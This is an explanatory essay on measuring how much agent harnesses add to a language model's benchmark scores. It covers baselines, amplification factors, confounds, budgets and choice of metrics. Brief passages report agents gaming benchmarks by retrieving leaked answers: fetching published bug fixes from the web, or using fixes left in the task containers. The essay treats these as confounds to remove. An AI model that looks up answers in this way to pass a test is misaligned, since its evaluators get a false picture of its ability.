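# Measuring How Much an AI System Adds to the Model Inside It

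## Models, the systems built around them, and the gap between their scores

A large language model is a trained neural network that turns an input text into an output text. It needs other software to open files, run programs or look up what it wrote yesterday, and to put the results into its next input. Most AI products therefore wrap their model in such software, which engineers call a *harness* or *scaffold*. The harness builds the model's input, runs its tools, checks its output and determines when to try again or stop. A *system* consists of one or more models together with their harness, tools and memory. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

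The same model can score very differently alone and inside a system. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, fixed 1.31% of a large set of real software bugs when it had to answer in one go, and 12.47% when a harness let it work step by step. Measuring that gap requires deciding what "alone" means and how much the system may spend, and checking whether the difference would hold up in a second run. The definition of "alone" can by itself change the gap severalfold.

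### A bug as a single question

The bugs in that comparison come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Each task consists of an issue, which is a user's report of something broken, and the project's whole codebase. On average, the issue is about 195 words long and the codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The answer must be a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. A grading program applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. The task counts as solved only if all the tests pass, including at least one that failed before the repair.

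A codebase of that size was far too large to fit in a 2023 model's prompt. Jimenez and colleagues therefore ranked the files with BM25, a standard search method that scores documents by the words they share with a query, and put as many of the top-ranked files as would fit into a single prompt with the bug description. Each model had one attempt at each bug, and Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of them.

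The search caused part of that failure. With room for 27,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), BM25 found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8% when the researchers put the right files into the prompt, and to 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the lines around the true repair. Changing the contents of the prompt tripled the score, with the same model, the same bugs and still only one call per bug.

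### The same bug inside a harness

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harness that lets a model work roughly as a human programmer would, by reading a little, searching, trying something and looking at the result. In a loop, the model outputs a short thought and one command, and the harness executes the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

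The harness first *builds the input* from the issue text for the bug, instructions, and documentation for the available commands. It then *runs tools*. When the model opens a file, the harness returns at most 100 lines, and when a search has more than 50 hits, it returns none of them and suggests a narrower query. It *trims the history* by collapsing every result older than the last five into a single line. It *checks* each edit with a linter, a program that detects malformed code, and discards edits that would break the file. It *retries* when the model's output does not have the required form, sending back an error message until it receives a valid command. It *stops* the run at the latest when the cost passes $4, and sends any existing edits to the grader.

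Yang and colleagues tested some of these parts by removing them, using GPT-4 Turbo on a 300-task subset. The full harness solved 18.0% of the tasks. The score fell to 10.3% without the special editing command, to 12.7% when the model saw whole files instead of 100-line windows, and to 15.0% when the history was left untrimmed. Adding software did not always help. With a search tool that showed its hits one at a time, the model solved 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool, because it tended to page through every hit until the money or the input space ran out. A difference of three percentage points is only nine of the 300 tasks, so the smaller effects may not be reliable.

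Those scores are now out of date. By early 2026, models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from the same benchmark. The system's basic design has changed less. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's current coding harness, which has recognisably the same design. Codex assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions, permissions and the user's request, executes any tool calls the model outputs, and repeats this until the model produces a message for the user. When the conversation exceeds a set number of tokens, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

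*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a formal definition with four conditions. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools that reach an outside environment, manage what enters and leaves the model's input, and include at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. The word also has an older sense, which causes confusion, in the term *evaluation harness*, meaning the program that hands out tasks and grades the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model together with the harness it runs in.

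### Series, parallel and hybrid orchestration

*Orchestration* determines which model call happens when and what information it receives. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Willison summarises common patterns from an Anthropic guide, and most of them fit under three headings.

In a *series* arrangement, each call feeds the next, as when one call writes a document and a second translates it. The SWE-agent loop is a long series, since every call starts from what the previous command returned. In a *parallel* arrangement, the calls run side by side and the system then combines their results. Several calls can each transcribe one page of a scanned document, or all of them can answer the same question and vote. A *hybrid* mixes the two. In Willison's example, an orchestrating call sends out searches of several sources at once, and the system then merges the results into one answer.

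### Isolated capability, effective capability and the amplification factor

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the benchmark score of model M in harness H as B(M, H). Let H₀ be a stated minimal harness, such as one prompt and one answer.

- *Isolated capability* is B(M, H₀), the model's score under that minimal baseline.
- *Effective capability* is B(M, H), the score of the same model inside a stated system, on the same tasks and with a stated budget of tokens, steps, time or money.
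- The *amplification factor* is the second divided by the first, A = B(M, H) / B(M, H₀), on a stated scale.

For GPT-4 Turbo, the factor is 12.47 / 1.31, or about 9.5, on the full benchmark and 18.00 / 2.67, or about 6.7, on the 300-task subset. Yang and colleagues also ran a middle case on the subset, with the same model in a loop with an ordinary command line and none of their special tools, and it solved 11.00%. With this as H₀, the factor falls to about 1.6. All three factors are correct, but the last measures only what well-designed tools add once the model can act, while the first two also include the gain from letting it act at all.

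The factor is unstable when the bare model's score is low. A score of 2.67% on 300 tasks is eight solved bugs, and if the bare model had happened to solve ten, the factor would have been 5.4. The system also spent more, an average of $1.67 for each bug it solved against $0.13 for the single question, so a factor reported without a budget is incomplete. The improvement can also be measured on other scales, such as compute-equivalent gain, which is how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

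### Why no score belongs to a model alone

B(M, H₀) still depends on a harness, so it isn't the score of the model alone. Somebody always has to write the prompt, choose how much randomness to allow in the output, set a maximum length and pick a computer to run the model on.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions that is about as simple as a benchmark gets. Four public code libraries for running it each put the questions in a different template, and their default temperatures (the randomness setting) are 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI varied the template and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no larger than repeated runs of a single setup produce. So on short questions, template and temperature matter little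 for a modern model, though every tester has to choose them. The company hosting the model mattered more in Epoch AI's tests, because some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. Testers also don't control the whole input. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server sets the order of the first items in the prompt and supplies the system message, the highest-priority instruction.

The effect is easy to see on long tasks. Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. Even the test machine's memory limit can affect the score. Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

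Writers disagree about where the harness begins. A prompt template doesn't meet de Macedo's four conditions for a harness, because it has no loop or tools. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, treat a single question as the limiting case of an agent, one that may call its model once and take no outside action. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts temperature and token limits as part of the harness. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, count even rewording a question to get a better answer as making a system, because the rewording happens outside the model's training. De Macedo's narrow definition is useful for sorting products, but a wide one is safer for measurement, because anything outside the trained network that can change the score has to be counted in H, or its effect will be attributed to the model.

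The line between M and H also moves over time. Asking a model to reason step by step began as a prompting technique, which is part of H. OpenAI then trained its o1 model to reason this way, as Schiestle and Imbrie recount, which made the technique part of M. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. An amplification factor therefore describes a particular model at a particular date, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for the next model.

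### Three kinds of gain that do not come from the base model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts these improvements by source.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model answers, through longer reasoning or more attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

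*Systems gain* comes from what developers build around a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of models. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain. That fits awkwardly with B(M, H), since fine-tuning changes the network and so produces a new M.

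*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens, or a government's private range for testing cyberattacks. It is the hardest of the three to estimate because the people who test models cannot access these assets.

Real systems combine these kinds of gain. An agent that hunts for software flaws gains both from its debugger and from trying many attacks. The phrase "does not come from the base model" should be read with some caution, because the model still limits what the additions can do. Longer reasoning, for example, did little for early language models. Models became good at using it only after reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

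### Who needs the measurement

Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same published score as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a description of a working agent. Which reading matters depends on who is asking, but only the last is well defined for current scores.

A developer testing a new model for dangerous abilities needs to estimate the highest B(M, H) that an outsider could reach with any harness they might plausibly build. Trying to draw out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*, and a low score after weak elicitation does little to show that the model lacks those abilities. Since nobody can try every harness, developers increasingly ask, according to Goemans and colleagues, what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

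A buyer has an easier job, because they only need to know whether the whole system scores well on their own tasks at an acceptable price. They don't need to know whether that score comes from the model or the harness.

To rank models, benchmark makers have to hold the harness H fixed, and Epoch AI considers a plain standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough. To find out what AI can do at its best, Epoch AI recommends leading products like Claude Code instead. One leaderboard cannot do both jobs well, because tuning the harness to each model undermines the comparison, while a fixed harness can understate the ability of a model that works poorly with it.

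Regulators have to consider harnesses that do not exist yet. Many current rules rely on tests that developers run before release, and Goemans and colleagues argue that such tests will protect less as more of the gain comes afterwards. They think how far a model's score can still rise after release is most predictable for inference gain, where regular scaling patterns are emerging, and less predictable for systems gain. For asset gain, they say even today's baseline is difficult to establish.

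## Choosing the baseline, the tasks and the conditions to hold equal

GPT-4 Turbo's amplification factor can be 6.7 or 1.6 depending on the baseline, so a tester first has to decide what the gap should measure and choose the baseline H₀ accordingly. They also need tasks on which a gap can show up, and they need to check that the system didn't do better only because it had more time, more memory or access to the internet.

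### A ladder of baselines

Testers mostly use four baselines. In order of how much help the model gets, they are:

1. *One prompt without tools.* The model receives the task, plus any files the tester selects, and answers once. The gap above this baseline shows what the whole system adds, including the plain ability to act.
2. *One prompt with a reasoning budget.* The model still has no tools, but it may reason at length, or answer several times while a simple program takes a majority vote. The gap shows what the system adds beyond extra computation.
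3. *A minimal loop with one tool.* The model issues a command, sees the result and continues. The gap shows what the rest of the harness adds once the model can act.
4. *The developer's own harness*, such as Claude Code for Claude or Codex for OpenAI's models. The gap shows whether a new system improves on what customers can already buy.

The usual minimal loops are ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, and mini-SWE-agent, a simpler agent from the research group that made SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and appends every step to one history. It never shortens the history, so a run ends when it no longer fits into the model's input.

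A minimal harness can still perform well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists published SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 of 73.2% in SWE-agent with extra tools, 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a full-featured framework. Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three, comes within a point of the best score, though the comparison is rough because the list mixes two versions of the model.

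### When a bare prompt tests clerical skill

A weak baseline inflates the gap because the system gets credit for everything the baseline lacks, including things nobody would call a capability. Single-prompt baselines are the most prone to this. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 31% of them in mini-SWE-agent but none when given a single 64,000-token prompt containing every file it needed, so the amplification factor is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

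This result doesn't show that the harness supplied all of the ability. Many of the failed answers were malformed patches, with wrong line numbers in their headers or changes to files that didn't exist. The patch format is strict, and human programmers use a program to generate patches from the edited files rather than writing them by hand. The prompts were also much longer than the histories in the loop, which generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Raju and colleagues attribute the loop's success to splitting the work into short steps. That may be right, but their comparison changes input length, output format and the chance to test a repair all at once.

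The problem has existed since the benchmark was introduced. Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model, SWE-Llama, to write patches, but the grading program could apply only a little over half of them.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the output format can matter. It tests OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, on 350 software bugs in eight programming languages. OpenClaw wasn't built for SWE-bench, so it needed an adapter, software that connects it to the benchmark. With a bare adapter, the model (GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai) had to write its patch as text in its final message. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software generated the patch from those edits.

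OpenClaw's score rose from 19.3% with the bare adapter to 71.2% with the full adapter, averaged over three runs. An earlier version of the paper, with one run each, reported 19.1% and 73.4%. The model and harness were the same throughout. The main problem with the bare adapter was patch text that the grader couldn't apply, and the full adapter reduced such failures to below 1.5%. The full adapter also changed the instructions and how the workspace was prepared, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim to know how much each change contributed. Still, anyone who compared OpenClaw using the bare adapter with a dedicated coding harness would have credited the coding harness with about 50 points that were due to the adapter.

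The remedy for a single-prompt baseline seems simple. The model can return whole rewritten functions or files, and software can turn them into a patch. The remaining gap between the baseline and the full system is then more plausibly due to the system's ability to act and check its work.

### When extra computation explains the gain

A system usually calls its model many times, so comparing it with a single answer from the model can't separate the effect of the system's design from the effect of extra attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several model calls use one another's output. The multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single model could also answer several times.

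In one of the audited studies, for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, and a debate among five copies of the model was right 71.5% of the time. The debate beat the single answer by 4.5 points, but a majority vote over the five answers that the copies gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, about three points more than the debate. The vote also took less computation, since it needed only the debate's opening round.

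This baseline does not always eliminate the gain. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate, and a method that combines answers from several models, used computation more efficiently than repeated sampling on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried the same two methods on the same benchmark with an open model, and neither beat voting at an equal number of tokens; debate scored 1.5 points lower. Because results differ between experiments, the reasoning-budget baseline has to be run for the system in question.

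### Simple loops against commercial harnesses

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, checked whether Claude Code and Codex, which have had a lot of engineering put into them, beat a plain loop. It did so because some readers suspected that its plain harnesses were holding models back. METR reports results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds about half the time.

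METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in its own harness, Triframe, and it repeated the measurements in Claude Code and Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

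Triframe, though, is more complex than either a minimal loop or Codex. Before every action, it makes one model call for advice on strategy, several parallel calls to propose actions, and further calls to rate the proposals. The GPT-5 result therefore shows that a commercial product did not beat a general research harness, and only the Opus result compares a product with a minimal loop. Preliminary runs had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was compared with whichever of METR's two harnesses seemed stronger for its model.

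METR checked whether the test might have been unfair. Opus 4.5 had a limit of 8 million tokens, and in Claude Code its score still seemed to be rising near the limit, so METR ran it again with 32 million. The result barely changed. A more serious worry is that Claude Code and Codex are designed for a human to check in from time to time, and METR's tasks have no human. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering to do more work, which no user was there to accept. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the variant that might suit Codex best. Both models are now old, so the result may not hold for current products.

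The CORE-Bench scores support the opposite conclusion. This benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team that runs it built a standard harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and the team confirmed this in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

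| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

With CORE-Agent as H₀, Claude Code has an amplification factor of about 1.9 for Opus 4.5 and about 0.8 for Opus 4.1. The benchmark's team was unsure why the two models differ. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

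If the tuning is responsible for the gap, Claude Code adds something. If the instructions are, CORE-Agent was lowering the score, and Opus 4.5 would have scored above 42% in an even simpler loop. A run in ReAct or mini-SWE-agent would have helped to show which explanation is right, but the post doesn't report one. I think METR's result, with the same model and the same product, makes the instructions a somewhat more likely explanation than a near-doubling of ability, though the tasks were different too.

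### A weak model inside the full system

All these baselines remove parts of the system but keep the model. Researchers can also do the opposite, replacing the model with a very weak one and keeping the rest of the system. If the score stays high, most of the performance comes from the parts around the model, and the score provides little evidence of how capable the system's usual model is.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in software security in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and a test program in which they had planted nine flaws. The full system found all nine. With the system's hand-built components switched off, the same model found none by a strict count and two by a looser one. Conventional analysis software accounted for nearly all of the full system's result.

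The gap of nine flaws to zero was measured on one small program, and the researchers had repeatedly adjusted their system against those same nine flaws. They warn against treating the gap as a general estimate. They also didn't try a larger model, so the experiment doesn't show how many flaws a strong model would have found by itself.

An even weaker baseline uses no model at all. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, where an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable source and clean them up. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The benchmark's harness retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing to decide.

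Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and graded the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models now scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the zeros are ambiguous in the same way as results from a bare prompt, because each model also had to copy out the whole cleaned list, and a weak model can fail at that even if its decisions were sound.

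### What makes a set of tasks suitable

Tasks need to take several steps, because a harness has no role in a single-step task. They also need an automatic grader that checks the result itself. ComtradeBench's original grader checked mainly whether a submission had the right form, and it gave the same score, 0.987, to correct records and to invented ones with matching documentation.

Graders can also reject valid answers. In CORE-Bench, this happened on eight tasks, for example over tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Correcting these problems raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Nobody had noticed them when the best agents scored around 20%. Such errors tend to hide part of a strong system's gain, but comparing the corrected 95% with the uncorrected 42% would exaggerate it, so any correction has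 to apply to both scores.

Scores should be well away from 0% and 100%. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 in three harnesses on 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it solved between 93.1% and 95.1% of them. Even a perfect harness could have raised the lowest score by only 6.9 points. A tester can use harder tasks, but should select them by difficulty labels assigned beforehand. If the tester selected tasks that the bare model had failed, a harness that added nothing would still appear to help, because the model would pass some of them on a second attempt anyway.

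Leaked answers can distort the gap in either direction. For example, a model that memorised the repairs during training may reproduce them even from a bare prompt, which raises the baseline. This is a concern for SWE-bench, whose tasks have been public since 2023. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), which investigates whether models have learned SWE-bench or memorised it, cites a 2026 statement by OpenAI that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability.

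If the test environment contains the answers, a system with tools can raise its score by finding them, which a model answering a single prompt can't do. Zheng and colleagues found that the containers for non-Python tasks still held the project's later history, including the official fix. When they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.

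Finally, the tasks should vary in how far an agent can divide the work. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (2026), a blog post that reviews the common benchmarks, sorts them roughly this way. Searching the web for obscure facts (BrowseComp) splits well into parallel searches, and planning a trip under many constraints (TravelPlanner) benefits from several agents with shared notes. Repairing one bug (SWE-bench) or writing one short function (HumanEval) doesn't split well. The sorting is sensible, but the post draws on papers with different models and budgets, so its figures can't be used to compare the benchmarks. Testing teams of agents only on SWE-bench will probably make them look worse than they are.

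Which suites still qualify? The table gives scores from 2026, except for CORE-Bench.

| Suite | Scores | Room for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5.5: 93.1–95.1%; Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 66.6–71.5% (Liu and Han) | Only for smaller models; memorisation likely |
| Its 45 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 5.5: 36–38 solved (Liu and Han) | Some, but too few tasks for small differences |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 71.5–81.7% (Zheng and colleagues) | Yes; leaks removed, but the tasks are public |
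| DABstep, hard data-analysis tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 71.3–76.0% (Liu and Han) | Yes |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 87.0–88.8% (Liu and Han) | Little |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5: 95% after corrections | None; its makers have opened a second, private set |

Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were still in the middle of the range in mid-2026. *ChainSWE* (2026) lists seven models, from GPT-5.4-nano at 52.4% to Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so a tester should check whether scores are still in that range before relying on the benchmark. Scores also depend on the harness. *ChainSWE* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 57.1%, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

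No suite in the table is a good test of dividing work. To test this, a tester would have to add something like BrowseComp or TravelPlanner, and first run a current model on it to see how much its score could still improve.

### What to hold equal

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, has a useful rule for which conditions to hold equal. It fixes the tasks and their environments, the exact model version, the software that serves the model, the size of the model's input, the deadline and the set of random seeds. Everything else (prompts, tool formats, rules for retrying and stopping, limits on output) belongs to the harness and may differ, because it is part of what the experiment compares.

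Steps, time and tokens don't measure the same thing. One step in Triframe involves many model calls, while one step in ReAct involves a single call. Zheng and colleagues therefore use time as their main limit, with 3,600 seconds per task. But time includes delays at the company that hosts the model. Tokens are closer to what the user pays for. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that harnesses with the same model differed by 0 to 8 points in pass rate, but by a factor of up to 40 in tokens per solved task.

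If the baseline has different tools from the system, the comparison measures the effect of the tools as well as the design. This can easily happen even in a careful study, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In a preregistered study, Starace compared ReAct with two more structured harnesses on five models. The largest difference was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where ReAct scored lowest.

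But ReAct had a web browser, while the structured harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace reports this as a departure from the plan, and some unknown part of the 28 points may come from the search tool. Reasoning was also off for every model, contrary to the plan, which may have left more for a planning harness to contribute. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counts those as failures, the difference is 14 points.

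*Network access.* In Liu and Han's early runs, the system fetched the published repair from the web in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they discarded those runs and cut the connection. Tasks that need the web require a list of forbidden sites, which Epoch AI points out needs constant maintenance.

*Access to the model.* A model can behave differently depending on which programming interface is used to reach it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface than with the older standard one. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If the system uses the newer interface and the baseline the older one, the difference will look like a gain from the harness. Hosts also introduce errors, such as refusing requests when busy, and a tester who counts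 these as wrong answers will lower the score of whichever side encountered them. Epoch AI also found that hosts made more mistakes with new models, which are the ones testers most want to evaluate, than with established ones.

### Anthropic's test of machine resources

The machine that runs the agent's commands also matters. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves through a command line. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

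With strictly enforced resource limits, 5.8% of the runs failed because of infrastructure problems, such as brief spikes in memory use. This fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% without a limit. The share of solved tasks rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the most generous, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

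Raising resources to three times the recommended amount hardly changed the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 because the extra resources let the agent solve tasks in new ways. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. This works when there is plenty of memory, but when there is little, the run crashes before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

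The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a separate, higher limit, close enough that scores at the two differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met that test. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the settings are known to match. Tight limits make a system's contribution over the bare model look smaller, because a single prompt runs no programs and so loses nothing on a small machine.

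### Equal budgets and products as shipped

Two ways of handling the budget are defensible. In an *equal-budget* comparison, both sides have the same limit. In an *as-shipped* comparison, each side runs with its normal settings and the tester records how much it used.

An equal budget is right for the question of whether a design makes better use of resources, for example whether five agents that talk to each other do better than five that don't. Exact equality on every resource is usually impossible. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to tools or checking programs. The tester declares in advance which of them to match. An unequal comparison can then still be informative, under a simple rule:

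- If the system scores higher and the baseline used at least as much of every declared resource, the system has a real advantage over that baseline.
- If the system scores no higher and the baseline used no more, the system's design has no advantage at that budget.
- In every other case, the comparison leaves the question open.

GPT-4 Turbo's gain on SWE-bench falls under the last case, since the harness also spent more. To test whether the extra spending explains the gain, one would have to spend the same money on repeated single prompts and count the bugs they fix. A majority vote won't work there, because two good patches rarely match word for word. For free-form answers like these, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a baseline in which one more model call reads all the attempts and picks one or combines them.

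Harnesses with the same token limit may also use different numbers of tokens. One may finish early while another reaches the limit with its work half done. METR's extra run with four times the tokens is an easy way to check for this, but a graph of the score at each level of token use is better.

The as-shipped comparison is right for a buyer, who will use the product with its normal settings and pay whatever it costs. It is also the more realistic test of a harness as a whole, since a limit may disable the checks and retries that make it good. As a compromise for practical use, Vats and Golev recommend picking the combination of model and harness with the highest pass rate within the tokens and waiting time the user can accept.

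Liu and Han chose to test the as-shipped versions of Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. They recorded the exact version of each, which is essential because popular harnesses release updates more than twice a day. They still had to make some adjustments. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails without a network, so they installed it beforehand. Claude Code reached models from other companies through a compatibility layer. Testing a harness as shipped always involves some decisions like these, which evaluators have to record.

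### A record of what was run

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a standard form for this, called a harness card, which has seven layers. The example in the right-hand column is the most elaborate harness from their experiment with three models and three harnesses.

| Layer | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, access to files and network, limits on time and steps | Isolated container; 50 steps of up to 120 seconds |
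| Tool | The tools, how the model sees them, how errors reach it | Only tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; structured error messages |
| Context | Maximum input, how the harness shortens, searches and stores the history | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; search returns the five best matches |
| Scheduling | The loop, rules for stopping, retrying, delegating and undoing | Three attempts after a failure; can go back up to three saved states |
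| Observability | Logs and saved states that let others examine a failure | Complete logs; last ten states |
| Verification | Checks on the output, tests, detection of odd behaviour | Self-checks, validation of all output, alarms for repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, secrets, points where a human must approve | List of permitted tools |

A card like this would have made the difference in tools in Starace's study obvious. But its seven layers have no explicit field for the machine's memory, the model's reasoning setting, the programming interface, or the adapter between harness and benchmark, which mattered so much for OpenClaw. They also record limits but not actual spending, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues publish their costs and model settings separately. A tester could add these fields and use Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's labels to mark each of the six resources in *PACE* as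 controlled, approximately matched, measured but unequal, or unreported.

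## Expressing the gain as a number

A fair comparison produces two pass rates for the same model on the same tasks: p₀ under the baseline (isolated capability) and p₁ inside the system (effective capability). The formula used to combine them into a single number can determine which of two systems seems better.

### One example, five measures

Suppose system A lifts one model from 20% to 40%, and system B lifts another from 80% to 96%. Which harness adds more?

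| Measure | Formula | System A | System B | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | p₁ − p₀ | 20 | 16 | A |
| Ratio of scores (amplification factor) | p₁ / p₀ | 2.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Ratio of error rates (lower is better) | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 0.75 | 0.20 | B |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 2.67 | 6.0 | B |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 25% | 80% | B |

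The odds are successes per failure. The odds for A's model rise from one success per four failures to two per three, and for B's from four successes per failure to 24. The odds ratio equals the ratio of scores divided by the ratio of error rates (2.0 / 0.75 for A, 1.2 / 0.20 for B), so it reflects both the extra successes and the avoided failures. The share of the gap closed is one minus the ratio of error rates.

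The measures disagree because scores can't exceed 100%. From a baseline of 80%, even a perfect system has an amplification factor of only 1.25, so by that measure no system built around B's model could beat system A.

Treating any of these numbers as a fixed property of a harness also means predicting how other models will score in it. Suppose we put A's model, which solves 20% alone, into system B. It will reach 36% if B always adds 16 points, 24% if B always multiplies the score by 1.2, 60% if B's odds ratio is constant, and 84% if B always closes the same share of the gap. Only an experiment can show which prediction is right, but some predictions can be ruled out without one. For example, applying system A's factor of 2.0 to a model that already solves 80% gives an impossible 160%.

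### Which measure for which decision

The *difference in points* suits anyone with a fixed number of tasks. Out of 100 tasks a month, staff have 20 fewer to do with A and 16 fewer with B, so A saves more labour.

The *ratio of error rates* is better when the staff who repair failures are the bottleneck. If they can repair 20 failures a month, B's model could take on 100 tasks a month alone and 500 inside the system. A's model could take on 25 alone and 33 inside the system.

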